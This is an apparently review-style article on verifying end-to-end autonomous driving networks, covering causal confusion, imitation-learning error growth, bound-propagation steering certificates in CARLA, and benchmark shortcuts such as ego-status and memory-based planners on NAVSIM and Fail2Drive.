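If the van and the pedestrian always appear together in the recordings, and the expert always brakes fully, every pair of weights that adds up to 1 fits the data perfectly, including w_v = 1 and w_p = 0. An auxiliary loss for detecting pedestrians trains the network to compute p correctly, but that loss doesn't include w_p, so w_p can stay at zero. When a pedestrian appears without the van, b equals w_p, and the car may not brake at all.

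Real recordings also contain pedestrians without vans, and those examples raise w_p. The size of the increase depends on how common such examples are, which a more accurate pedestrian detector doesn't change.

One possible remedy is to give the planner only readable outputs. Weng and colleagues tested something close to this by cutting the planner off from the grid. Given bounding boxes from the motion module instead, the planner had an average error of 1.10 metres and a collision rate of 0.97 percent. Given the module's queries, from which the network computes those boxes, it had an average error of 0.54 metres and a collision rate of 0.14 percent. The queries evidently contain useful information that the boxes lack. Passing on only the boxes makes the planner's input easy to inspect but brings back the losses of a modular pipeline. Most of those losses can be avoided by passing on the queries,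 but then the boxes show only part of what the planner receives.

Another remedy is to reward plans that are consistent with the network's own perception. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) does this with three extra training signals derived from the map elements and the predicted movements of other road users. These signals penalise a plan that drives through a detected pedestrian. But a plan that stops for the van already avoids the pedestrian, so such scenes still don't train the planner to use the pedestrian detection.

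To find out what a trained planner uses, an engineer can remove one query at a time and measure how far the path moves. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with SparseDrive, which also represents road users as queries. It compared each object's influence on the path with its physical relevance, calculated from its class, its time to collision and whether it was in the car's way. On average, removing a relevant object moved the path 9.5 times as far as removing an irrelevant one, but in some frames an irrelevant object had as much influence as a relevant one.

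That average is encouraging, but the definition of relevance is narrow. A van parked beside the road would count as irrelevant, although a careful driver might slow down in case it hides a pedestrian. The calculation also relies on SparseDrive's own detections, so it can't identify the influence of an object that has no query.

### Writing text before the path

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes in images and text and produces text and a driving path. Engineers usually build one from a language model already trained on large amounts of text and images. An encoder converts the camera images into tokens, the units that a language model processes. The model then generates new tokens one at a time, each of which can depend on the images and all earlier tokens.

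EMMA, a research model from Waymo, is one example of driving with a language model. Vanhoucke's *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* describes how EMMA, which is based on Google's Gemini, takes in camera images and text giving a high-level command and the car's recent movements, then outputs the points of the future path. EMMA was separate from the software in Waymo's robotaxis, according to 4brad's *Waymo Builds A Vision Based End-To-End Driving Model, Like Tesla/Wayve*.

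When a VLA writes an explanation before the path, the probability of the whole output is

P(text, path | images) = P(text | images) × P(path | text, images)

The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of this product, which splits into one term for the text and one for the path. The text term rewards matching the sentences in the training data, such as "a pedestrian is waiting, so stop before the crossing", and the path term rewards matching the expert's path.

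The images appear in both factors, so the model can predict the path from them without using the text. If the van in the image is enough to predict that the expert stopped, the path term can reach its minimum even when the sentence has no influence. In some VLAs, a separate decoder produces the path from the language model's internal features, so the path need not depend on the written words.

The text is the easiest intermediate output to read, and an engineer can edit it to see whether the path changes. A later section covers such tests. Hiding the images from the path stage would force the path to depend on the text, but the text would then have to describe every distance and movement precisely enough for steering. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) gives two reasons for not driving with a vision-language model alone: it responds too slowly,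 and it isn't good enough at judging where things are. Waymo uses one to supply "hints" to a faster system.

### What companies have disclosed

Companies describe their commercial systems in much less detail than researchers describe UniAD. The fullest accounts come from GM, Waymo and Tesla. *Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026) is by GM's director of onboard autonomy. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the structure of its main model. *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (Elluswamy, 2026) is a conference talk by Tesla's vice president of AI, available as a third-party transcript. The last column of the table covers the stage that generates the path.

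| Company | Readable intermediate outputs | Stated purpose | Does the path stage use them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM | Tracks of road users, map | Generating and checking paths, training rewards, testing parts of the system | Yes, together with learned features |
| Waymo | Objects, semantic attributes, elements of the road network | Checking paths on board, simulation, feedback for training | Apparently, together with learned features |
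| Tesla | Vehicles, traffic lights, road boundaries, 3D reconstructions, language | Debugging, and helping to produce the right action | Not clear |

In GM's Compound AI, as in UniAD, the path stage has more than one source of information. Agarwal argues that readable outputs make it easier to trace a failure to its cause, which would follow if the path depended mainly on the tracks and the map. But the path stage also receives learned features, so a correct track could go unused, and the features could make up for a missing one. Agarwal gives no measurements of how much the path relies on each source. The article describes a design shared by products ranging from basic driver assistance to driverless cars, not the software in a particular vehicle.

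Waymo uses two encoders. One combines camera, lidar and radar data into objects and features for quick reactions, and the other is a vision-language model for unusual scenes. The second encoder can prompt the car to turn round if, for example, a vehicle is on fire ahead, even when the lane is clear. A decoder uses the output of both to predict other road users' behaviour, draw maps and generate the car's path. During training, error signals pass back through the entire model. Smaller models with a similar structure run in the cars.

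A separate layer then checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo calls this layer independent, but it wrote in an earlier post that the objects and road elements identified by the main model make such checking possible. If the layer relies on those objects and the main model misses a pedestrian, both the plan and the check could fail to account for that pedestrian. Waymo has not disclosed enough to determine whether the layer relies on them.

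Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. Waymo published no test results to support this claim. Axios notes that the standards Waymo favours also suit a company with a long head start.

Tesla's network takes in camera video, navigation data, the car's movements and audio, and its final output is the next steering and acceleration command. Elluswamy describes the other outputs as a way to debug the system, but also as "reasoning traces" that help produce the correct action. The talk doesn't specify how these outputs are connected to the command. If the network produces them in parallel with the command, as in PARA-Drive, learning to produce them can improve the shared features, but the command isn't computed from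 them. If the network computes the command from them, an error in one could explain a wrong action. Elluswamy says that engineers can trace a wrong action back to the faulty reasoning, which requires the second arrangement or separate evidence that the command depends on the outputs.

Public descriptions of Wayve are more general. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Wayve trains one foundation model for the entire driving task. Axios groups Wayve with Tesla and Waabi as companies whose networks turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Neither description rules out auxiliary outputs, which Tesla's network has.

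Hu and colleagues cited Mobileye and NVIDIA product material from 2022 as examples of multi-task learning, in which several output layers share one set of features. That classification is too old to establish how either company's current products plan a path. NVIDIA's researchers were testing PARA-Drive in 2024, but it was a research network with only open-loop results, and it doesn't show what NVIDIA supplies to carmakers.

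## Keeping the car in its lane

Lane keeping is the easiest of the six jobs to check in an end-to-end network, because the requirement is a distance and a small network with one camera and one output can do the whole job. End-to-end driving also began with lane keeping.

### ALVINN and PilotNet

The ALVINN network had 1,217 inputs, 29 hidden units and 45 outputs for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. Pomerleau (1989) trained it on 1,200 computer-generated road images. It then steered a converted van along a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second.

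ALVINN learned its own features, and these depended on the roads in its training images. A typical hidden unit responded to whole roads in certain positions when all the training roads had the same width, but to just one edge of the road when widths varied. Two networks can therefore do the same job with different internal features, which makes it hard to specify in advance what a probe should find.

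A later version learned from a human driver in about five minutes. The driver kept to the middle of the road, so training faced the distribution shift problem described earlier, as Pomerleau explains in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. To address this, the software made 14 extra copies of each camera image, shifted left or right in steps of 25 centimetres, and adjusted the steering direction for each. This version drove at up to 20 miles an hour, the van's top speed.

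In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) at NVIDIA trained PilotNet, a network of 250,000 parameters, to steer using about 72 hours of recorded driving. Cameras to the left and right of the central one supplied off-centre views, and software generated others. The team labelled each of these views with the steering that would bring the car back to its proper position in two seconds. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98 percent of the time, excluding lane changes and turns. If each takeover lasted six seconds, as the team assumed in its simulator, the driver took over about once every five minutes.

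*The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports that the best version of PilotNet could steer for an average of about 500 kilometres on highways between takeovers, up from about 10 for early versions. The network now produced a trajectory for a separate controller to follow, rather than a steering angle, because the same angle produces different paths on different cars and road surfaces. The team had also changed the training target from the human driver's path to the centre of the lane, as marked by people.

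Some of the failures are more informative than the averages. An early test robot drifted off a path after a few tens of metres because its training images included sideways shifts but no rotations. Before a demonstration in Las Vegas, the team tuned a car to the course in rainy weather. It drove worse when the sun came out, and it failed to stay in its lanes after the fences and banners around the course changed. More training data fixed both problems, but only after the failures showed what was missing.

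The altered images also had a flaw that a network could exploit. NVIDIA's software treated the world as flat, so it distorted poles and other upright objects, and the distortion depended on how far it had shifted the view. A network could learn to steer by the distortion instead of the road. NVIDIA's simulator made its images in the same way, so such a network might drive well in the simulator and badly on the road. Bojarski and colleagues report that in one case, tuning for better simulator results made the car drive worse on the road.

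### Why small errors grow

Shifted images are one remedy for distribution shift, whose effects Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, put into numbers. Suppose a policy has a probability ε of choosing the wrong action at each step, measured on the expert's recordings, and a drive lasts T steps. If mistakes had no effect on what the camera saw next, the policy would make Tε mistakes on average. But the first mistake may take the car somewhere that the recordings don't cover, and the policy may then be wrong at every remaining step. With T chances to make that first mistake and up to T steps lost each time, the expected number can reach the order of

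T × ε × T = T²ε

At ten steering commands a second, T is 600 for one minute of driving. If ε is one in 10,000, the first calculation gives 0.06 mistakes and the second gives up to 36.

That is the worst case, and the extra cost is smaller if the car can recover. Let u be the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If ε is now the error rate on the policy's own driving, the extra cost over the whole drive is at most uTε. An expert can bring a car back to the middle of its lane in a few seconds, so u should stay small however long the drive. The error rate therefore has to be low in the situations that the policy itself gets into.

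DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is Ross and colleagues' method for collecting examples of those situations:

1. Record the expert driving and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Let the policy drive, and save what it encounters.
3. Ask the expert for the correct action in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on everything.
5. Repeat from step 2, and keep the policy that does best in validation.

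In a kart-racing game on a track that floats in space, training on more laps by the expert did not reduce how often the kart fell off, because the laps were all much alike. With DAgger, which added one lap of about 1,000 examples per round, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds and never after fifteen.

The drawback is that a half-trained policy has to drive, which is harmless in a game but dangerous on a road. Shifting images avoids this danger but covers only the errors that engineers anticipated, as the missing rotations showed.

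More recent theory is less reassuring about steering. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) studied actions that, like a steering angle, can take any value in a range. They proved that a learned policy's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the system being controlled settles by itself after a disturbance. In their construction, the expert's recordings fit two possible systems, and feedback that stabilizes one destabilizes the other. No learning algorithm can avoid this if it has only those recordings and must produce a smooth policy that gives a single action for each situation.

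The theorem shows that such systems exist, and PilotNet's 500 kilometres suggest that highway steering is not usually one of them. The theorem also has exceptions that matter in practice. Plain imitation works if the recordings spread widely enough around the expert's usual path, which fits the experience with ALVINN and PilotNet. Committing to several actions at a time can also help. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both remedies, on the grounds that a better learning procedure alone would not be enough.

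### How much steering error a lane allows

These results concern how errors grow, but a test also needs a limit. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, derived one for a simulated Tesla Model 3. Their lane is 3.500 metres wide and the car, with its mirrors, 2.164 metres. A car in the middle of the lane therefore has

(3.500 − 2.164) / 2 = 0.668 metres

on each side. PilotNet's simulator counted a failure only when the car was a full metre from the centre of the lane. In this lane, a third of a metre of the Tesla would already be over the marking.

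The next step is to convert the distance into a steering error, using the bicycle model, which treats the car as if it had one front wheel and one rear wheel. Let v be the speed, L the distance between the axles and δ the angle of the front wheel in radians. For small angles the car turns at a rate of vδ/L. If the steering is wrong by a constant Δδ, then after t seconds the car is pointing in the wrong direction by vΔδt/L. Multiplying this by v gives its sideways speed, and adding up the sideways movement over T seconds gives an offset of

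y = v²T²Δδ / (2L)

With y = 0.668 metres, v = 8.94 metres per second (20 miles an hour), T = 1.85 seconds and L = 3.005 metres, the largest tolerable Δδ is 0.0147 radians, or 0.84 degrees. The networks represent steering as a fraction of the maximum angle, 70 degrees, so the tolerance on that scale is 0.0120.

T, the time an error lasts before the car corrects it or leaves the lane, is harder to measure than lane width, car width or speed. Ghalan and colleagues fitted T to simulated highway driving, using the steering bias at which laps began to go wrong. The tolerance depends on the square of T, so even a small change in T matters.

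### Bounding the output without driving

A lap in fog tests one density of fog. To cover the range between clear weather and full fog, Ghalan and colleagues rendered both images from the same camera position and blended them:

x(s) = x_clear + s × (x_fog − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1

The image is clear at s = 0 and shows the full fog at s = 1. Testing only a few values of s can miss the largest change in steering, which may occur between them. Bound propagation avoids this by using the network's weights to calculate limits on the steering that hold for every value of s in the range.

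A toy network shows how it works. Write r(x) for the larger of x and 0, an operation called a ReLU that many networks apply at each hidden unit. Let the steering change be

f(s) = s − r(2s − 1)

This is zero at s = 0 and s = 1, so tests in clear weather and full fog reveal no problem, but it is 0.5 at s = 0.5.

- **Intervals.** The simplest method tracks the lowest and highest possible value at each stage. As s goes from 0 to 1, 2s − 1 goes from −1 to 1, so r(2s − 1) is between 0 and 1. Subtracting it from a number between 0 and 1 gives limits of −1 and 1. They are correct but too wide, because the calculation ignores the fact that both numbers depend on the same s.
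- **Straight lines.** A method called CROWN keeps track of that dependence by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. Here r(2s − 1) is never above s and never below s − 0.5. So f(s) is between 0 and 0.5, which is exactly right. The lower line can have various slopes, and a poor choice gives looser limits. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for good slopes.
- **Splitting.** If the limits are still too wide, the range can be cut up. For s below 0.5 the ReLU is off and f(s) = s. Above 0.5 it is on and f(s) = 1 − s. Each half has a maximum of 0.5, and the worse of the two limits holds for the whole range.

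Ghalan and colleagues used plain CROWN and split the range of s into 16 pieces. With only four pieces, one of their bounds had been 7 percent above the tolerance.

Such bounds can be too wide but never too narrow, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. A bound that stays within the tolerance proves the property for every image in the set. If the bound goes outside the tolerance, the cause may be a real violation or just a loose calculation. In this research, "certified" means that the bound stayed within the tolerance, not that the system is approved for road use.

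One image is little evidence about a whole lap, so the calculation covers places about 14 metres apart along the road. At each place, it takes the difference between the network's steering on the blended image and on the clear image. It then averages these differences over the lap, so left and right differences offset each other. The network gets a certificate if the average stays within 0.0120 of zero, whatever the value of s at each place.

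### Laps and certificates on two roads

The tests used two roads in CARLA, a highway loop and an urban arterial road with tighter corners. Ghalan and colleagues trained two small networks for each road, one in clear conditions only and the other in clear weather, fog, night and low sun. A larger network similar to PilotNet first learned from an expert, a simple path-following program. The small networks then learned from the larger one, with rounds of DAgger at both stages.

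Each network drove three laps in each condition, with the fog, darkness or low sun at full strength. The table gives the largest distance from the centre of the lane, which must not exceed 0.668 metres, and whether the network got a certificate. It omits the laps in clear weather, where the difference from clear is zero by definition.

| Road and training | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
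| Highway, clear only | 0.40 m, certified | Left the lane, not certified | Left the lane, not certified |
| Highway, mixed | 0.11 m, certified | 0.26 m, certified | 0.16 m, certified |
| Arterial, clear only | Left the lane, not certified | Left the lane, not certified | Left the lane, not certified |
| Arterial, mixed | 0.59 m, not certified | 0.30 m, not certified | 0.67 m, certified |

Laps and certificates agree in ten of the twelve cases, including all six on the highway. But the researchers used the highway to fit T and choose their criterion, so the agreement there is partly a result of the fitting. They had first tested the single worst image on the route, but dropped that measure because it rejected networks that drove cleanly. The arterial road, where they kept the same T, is the fairer test, and four of its six cases agree.

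Both disagreements involve the mixed-trained network, which stayed in its lane in fog and at night but was not certified for either condition. No single strength of fog or darkness took its average steering change outside the tolerance. But the calculation allows the strength to differ at each of 133 places, and some combinations took the average change to 1.18 times the tolerance in fog and 1.21 times at night. The network actually produces these changes, so they are not a result of loose bounds.

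How much that matters depends on the condition. Fog can be patchy, but it is unlikely to form the exact pattern that pushes the steering the same way every time. Darkness doesn't come and go every 14 metres, so we can learn little from the refusal at night about any drive that could happen. The refusal in fog looks more like a useful warning. The car used 0.59 of its 0.668 metres there, and when the researchers trained sixteen additional mixed-trained networks for this road, none passed a stricter driving test.

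The mixed-trained network's certificate for low sun is harder to defend. On the low-sun laps, the car used its entire allowance, to the nearest centimetre, and came closer to failing than in either of the conditions without a certificate. One reason may be that the certificate limits only the change from clear weather. The tolerance assumes a car that starts in the middle of the lane, but this network was already up to 0.40 metres off centre on clear laps.

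### Did the bounds find a failure between the tests?

The study's most striking result came from the clear-trained network on the arterial road. The table shows the network's average steering change as a multiple of the tolerance, so a value above 1 is a violation.

| Condition | At full strength | At the worst single strength |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.69 | 1.01, at 41 percent |
| Low sun | 0.37 | 1.87, at 60 percent |

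The network would have passed in both conditions if the calculation had been done only at full strength, yet the car left its lane on every lap. Ghalan and colleagues attribute this to the intermediate peaks and conclude that the failure occurred between the test cases.

The failed laps ran in 100 percent fog, where the car's computed bias was within tolerance, so a violation at 41 percent fog cannot by itself explain why the car left its lane. The calculation gave the right verdict but didn't identify what went wrong on those laps.

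The averaging could be the cause. The tolerance is for an error that lasts 1.85 seconds, but the average covers 133 places and more than three minutes of driving. Suppose the steering is wrong by five times the tolerance at three places in a row, or about five seconds of driving. That is easily enough to take the car out of its lane, but it adds only 15/133, or 0.11, of the tolerance to the average. An equal error in the other direction at the next bend would cancel this increase.

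Compounding error could also explain the failed laps. The calculation uses one camera position at each place along the route, so the bound doesn't apply to the views the camera records once the car begins to drift. The clear-trained network may have made a small error in the fog and then been unable to recover. The published results aren't enough to determine which explanation is right. Recording the steering error throughout the failed laps would help.

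The fog result also depends heavily on T. If T were 1.83 seconds instead of 1.85, the peak would fall from 1.01 to 0.99 and the violation would disappear. According to Ghalan and colleagues, much larger changes in T don't alter the highway verdicts. The low-sun violation would also remain at 1.5 seconds, a typical reaction time for surprised human drivers, with a peak of 1.23.

A 41 percent blend of a foggy image with a clear one does not look like thinner fog, because real fog hides distant things more than near ones. If a fog lets through 74 percent of the contrast of a lane marking 10 metres away and 5 percent at 100 metres, the blend raises these figures to 89 and 61 percent. Real fog thin enough to let through 89 percent at 10 metres would let through only 33 percent at 100 metres, so the blend shows far too much of the distant road. Similarly, a blend of day and night images does not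 look like dusk, because it combines half-strength daylight with half-strength headlight beams.

The researchers' first attempt at simulating fog suggests that such differences matter. They used a mathematical model that matched CARLA's foggy images fairly well, but the network reacted to it far more strongly than to the simulator's fog. They did not run a similar check on the blends. The direct test would be to drive laps in CARLA with its fog set to lower densities, which they leave to future work.

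Even so, the calculation is a quick way to choose which conditions to test. It took a few minutes on one graphics processor, about as long as driving one test case. A few laps could confirm or refute its prediction about low sun at 60 percent strength. Testing only at full strength would not have produced that prediction.

### Larger networks and faster cars

The verified networks have between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs. They use one camera, control only the steering and drive at a constant 20 miles an hour. The tolerance shrinks with the square of the speed. At 60 miles an hour, with the same T, it would be 0.09 degrees instead of 0.84, and a network would need bounds nine times as tight to get a certificate.

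Verification tools can handle larger networks than these, depending on what they have to check. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that the largest network in this annual competition for such tools was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. But in the benchmark devoted to vision transformers, which belong to the family of networks behind language models, both networks had fewer than 80,000 parameters. The people who proposed them had cut the number of layers to make verification feasible. The tools also only had to check whether the network's answer stays the same when every pixel may change by up to 1/255 of its range, which is far less than the change fog causes. Another benchmark includes vision transformers in networks of at least 500,000 parameters, but only five input numbers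 vary. A model that drives with the help of a language model can have billions of parameters.

Memory is one obstacle. In one of Vorobyov and Ilyushin's tests, a network's weights took up 1.5 megabytes, but the adjustable slopes of its bounding lines took about 1.5 gigabytes. Dividing the weights between two processors cut peak memory by 34 to 39 percent on wide networks when the tool ran plain CROWN. It no longer reduced peak memory when the tool also had to split the problem into many pieces, because the slopes then accounted for most of the memory used.

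Depth also makes the bounds looser, because looseness builds up from layer to layer. In the steering study, spreading the same number of ReLUs over more layers made the bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times as wide. Verification tools are improving fast, though. Two researchers using an AI coding agent took two months to build the verifier that came second in the 2026 competition.

For steering, the harder part may be describing the right set of images. Blends have one adjustable number, so splitting its range into pieces takes little computation, but they leave out a car that is off centre or pointing the wrong way. One of the competition's benchmarks includes both errors. It joins a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway to a second network that generates the camera image from four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two that stand for the surroundings. A tool can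 then bound the steering over a range of positions. The proof covers generated images, however, so it applies to a real camera only as far as the generator is accurate.

The remaining problem is to extend results about single images to a whole drive. Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020) point out in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* that tools for proving properties of motion over time need the positions of the car and its surroundings as inputs, while tools for image networks treat each image separately. Ghalan and colleagues connected image analysis to the car's motion with the bicycle model and an average over the lap. A contract, covered in a later section, connects them by stating how large an error in the estimated lane position the controller can tolerate at every moment.

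## Understanding the scene, and passing tests without doing so

A tester can check lane keeping by measuring one distance. Scene understanding has no single measure like that, because a driver needs several kinds of information, and most of what is in view doesn't affect what the car should do next.

### What a driver has to know

The most basic information is free space, the part of the road that the car can drive over without hitting anything. Finding it doesn't require identifying the obstacles, since a hay bale, a fallen tree and an overturned trailer all block a lane. Identification matters more for objects that may move, such as a pedestrian at the kerb who may step out. Signals include traffic lights and signs, as well as brake lights and an ambulance's flashing lights, which help a driver anticipate what other vehicles will do.

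The driver also has to work out which of these facts matter for the next action. A car needs to change its path for a traffic cone in its own lane but not for one in the next lane. A detector gets the same credit for finding either cone.

Detection accuracy therefore measures only part of the job. Detection scores usually give every object the same weight, so a detector that finds 99 of the 100 objects along a street may have missed the one in the car's lane. Engineers also score detectors only on labelled classes, so a missed hay bale may not count as an error.

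Scoring the driving itself avoids these problems, but then a car can pass by using a shortcut.

### Causal confusion and the car's own speed

Causal confusion occurs when a policy learns to respond to something that accompanies the expert's action rather than to what caused it. Pim de Haan and colleagues described it in 2019 with the example of a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. If the camera can see the light, a network can learn to brake whenever the light is on.

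Suppose the recordings contain ten frames a second, and the driver brakes once a minute for three seconds. The light comes on one frame after the driver starts to brake and goes out one frame after the driver stops. The rule "brake if the light is on" is then wrong in two of every 600 frames, so it matches the driver 99.7 percent of the time. But when the network drives by this rule, the car never brakes, because the light only comes on after braking has started.

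Covering the light removes only the most obvious clue, because the car's speed and acceleration also show that it is already braking. The inertia problem described earlier, in which a stationary car stays stationary, arises in the same way.

Researchers found a large shortcut of this kind in the open-loop nuScenes tests they had been using to compare planners. As *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) recounts, a small network called AD-MLP received only the car's own motion, its recent path and a navigation command, yet its open-loop scores were competitive with those of planners that used cameras. A second network, Ego-MLP, did well even without the recent path. Researchers call the car's speed, acceleration and navigation command its ego status.

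The result is less surprising given that the car continues straight ahead in most nuScenes frames, so its current speed is a good guide to where it will be three seconds later. But AD-MLP completed none of the 220 routes when it had to drive in Bench2Drive's closed-loop test.

NAVSIM, a later test, was meant to close this loophole. It leaves out scenes that a car could handle by keeping a constant velocity, and it replaces the distance from the human path with a four-second simulation that scores collisions, staying on the road, time to collision, progress and comfort. On the first version of NAVSIM, a network given only ego status scores 66.4 out of 100, while the best camera-based planners score almost 94. That gap appeared to show that a high score required understanding the scene.

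### Driving with old images

Löwens and colleagues tested this by separating static information from dynamic information. Static information covers the road layout, crossings and how crowded a place usually is. Dynamic information covers the road users who are there now, the colour of the traffic light and the weather. Their method gives a planner only the static part:

1. Take DrivoR, a planner that converts the camera images from one moment into 64 tokens, proposes several paths and selects the one it scores highest.
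2. Run its image encoder on the training drives, and store the tokens with the position and heading of the car.
3. During the test, withhold the current images. Retrieve up to ten stored moments from within 20 metres, at most one from each earlier drive.
4. Add each memory's position relative to the car, compress its 64 tokens to eight, and give them to the planner in place of the current scene.

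Most of the memories came from drives recorded weeks before or after the test scene. The researchers had fine-tuned the planner on such memories, and it still received the car's ego status, but it could not detect a pedestrian crossing during the test scene. The table compares this planner with the ordinary camera-based DrivoR and with a version that had neither cameras nor memories.

| Test | Cameras | Memories | Neither |
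|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM, version 1 | 93.7 | 91.1 | 72.9 |
| NAVSIM, version 2 | 46.7 | 45.0 | 28.3 |
| HUGSIM, scenes from nuScenes | 36.4 | 32.2 | 29.1 |
| RealEngine, closed loop | 88.2 | 72.3 | 55.1 |
| RealEngine, with added road users | 53.8 | 28.1 | 39.2 |
| Bench2Drive, driving score | 61.0 | 34.7 | 11.6 |
| Bench2Drive, success rate (%) | 30.5 | 9.5 | 2.4 |

On the first version of NAVSIM, the planner with memories beat two VLAs that had cameras, ReCogDrive (90.8) and AutoVLA (89.1). Replacing the memories with a detailed map gave a score of 86.6, so the memories contained useful information beyond the road layout, perhaps including how busy each place tends to be.

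Surprisingly, this planner rarely hit anything. It scored 98.3 for avoiding collisions, compared with 99.0 with cameras. This was partly because it drove more slowly, especially where traffic is usually dense, which lowered its progress score by four points. The car's ego status also helped. If the human driver had already begun to brake for a red light, the starting acceleration showed this, serving the same purpose as the dashboard light, and a memorized crossing showed where to stop. The test lasted only four seconds.

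Every Bench2Drive route begins with the car standing still, so the ego status provides no clue about how to drive. The routes are also much longer, and the planner has to deal with the results of its own driving. Without cameras, it succeeded on 3.3 percent of the 30 routes that involve pedestrians or cyclists, compared with 36.7 percent with cameras. But it completed all five routes on which a vehicle merges from a slip road, because slowing down before the merge was always enough. A planner can therefore pass even a closed-loop test with a shortcut if the same response works every time.

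A long test isn't enough either. HUGSIM's runs lasted up to 56 seconds, but its 87 nuScenes scenarios come from only 12 mostly straight routes, and the memories worked almost as well as cameras. In RealEngine, adding road users who weren't in the original recording made memories worse than no scene information.

The camera-based planner's high scores don't seem to come from memorising test locations. When the researchers removed all the Pittsburgh drives from its training data, its NAVSIM score in Pittsburgh rose from 39.0 to 42.7. The planner may still respond to traffic, including every pedestrian, but we can't tell from its NAVSIM score, because a planner that can't see pedestrians scores nearly as well.

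### Pairs of routes with one change

Taking away the cameras removes all information about the current scene at once. A more precise test changes one thing and keeps the rest. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) does this with 100 pairs of routes in CARLA. Both routes in a pair have the same road, starting point and traffic, but one is an ordinary CARLA route and the other has a targeted change, such as a deer crossing the road in place of a pedestrian. If a policy stops for the pedestrian but hits the deer, the road and the surrounding traffic can't be the reason.

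The changes belong to 17 new classes of scenario. All the routes are in one large CARLA map. They average 219 metres, which is short enough that a failure usually has one identifiable cause. Gerstenecker and colleagues ran each system three times. They also extended a rule-based expert to handle the new scenarios, using exact data from the simulator. It completed 97.0 percent of the ordinary routes and 95.3 percent of the changed ones, so nearly all the routes are passable. This doesn't prove that a car with only cameras could pass them, because the expert doesn't have to recognise anything.

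The table gives the success rates of the seven learned systems. Orion and SimLingo are VLAs, and PlanT 2.0 is a learned planner that receives the true positions of objects from the simulator.

| System | Input | Ordinary routes (%) | Changed routes (%) | Relative drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1 | 31.4 | 19.7 |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3 | 27.6 | 24.0 |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0 | 46.0 | 11.5 |
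| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7 | 56.7 | 19.8 |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3 | 55.0 | 30.6 |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5 | 61.1 | 22.2 |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 85.0 | 58.0 | 31.8 |

The drop is relative to each system's own success on the ordinary routes. For SimLingo it is (79.3 − 55.0) / 79.3, or 30.6 percent. The average over the seven systems is 22.8 percent, which corresponds to about 15 percentage points.

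To compare kinds of change, Gerstenecker and colleagues combine the driving score DS and the success rate SR into their harmonic mean:

HM = 2 × DS × SR / (DS + SR)

This is low if either number is low, and it is zero if the car never succeeds. The next table shows how much it changed for the four strongest systems.

| What the changed routes require | HiP-AD | SimLingo | TransFuser++ | PlanT 2.0 | Average |
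|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A response rarely shown in training, such as waiting at a blocked road | −46.6% | −64.2% | −43.9% | −59.7% | −53.6% |
| Steering round unfamiliar obstacles | −27.1% | −32.2% | −30.6% | −44.4% | −33.6% |
| Slowing or stopping for unfamiliar road users and signs | −5.6% | −9.0% | −7.8% | −6.2% | −7.2% |
| Ignoring things that don't matter | +4.1% | −5.9% | −2.2% | −13.7% | −4.4% |

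Relative changes mean little for the weaker systems. UniAD's result for steering around obstacles improved by 84 percent, but only from about 7 to 13 out of 100. Each scenario class also contains few routes, about six pairs on average.

The size of the drop depends partly on the ordinary route in the pair. When a deer replaces a pedestrian, both routes require the car to stop, but a blocked road is paired with the same road left empty. The car gets a nearly perfect score on the empty road, so the drop measures whether it can handle a blocked road at all, rather than whether it can apply a skill it showed on the ordinary route. Three of the four classes in the first row work this way, which makes that category look worse compared with the others.

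### Finding the faulty job

A failed route doesn't show whether perception or planning was at fault. Some of the systems output the objects they detect along with their plan, and PlanT 2.0 doesn't need to detect anything, so comparing them helps separate perception errors from planning errors.

In one class of scenario, trucks, vans or hay bales block the whole road, and the car has to wait 60 seconds until they disappear. Gerstenecker and colleagues show an example in which TransFuser++ correctly detects a blocking vehicle but plans to continue at full speed and hits it. Its auxiliary output contained the necessary information, so the fault lies somewhere between that information and the plan. This can happen in principle because, as in the PARA-Drive design described earlier, a network can detect an object correctly while its planner relies on other information.

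TransFuser++ failed differently at another obstacle. The object was clearly visible in the lidar data, but the network produced no box for it. This was a detection error, although a correct box might not have prevented the failure either.

PlanT 2.0 helps to settle that question because it receives the true positions, so detection errors can't explain its results. On blocked roads its combined score still fell by 69.5 percent, the largest drop of the four systems. The training routes contained only obstacles that a car could pass, and PlanT 2.0 evidently had not learned what to do when there was no way round. This is still a failure of scene understanding as defined earlier, which includes working out what objects mean for driving. The camera-based systems may have the same fault and make perception errors as well.

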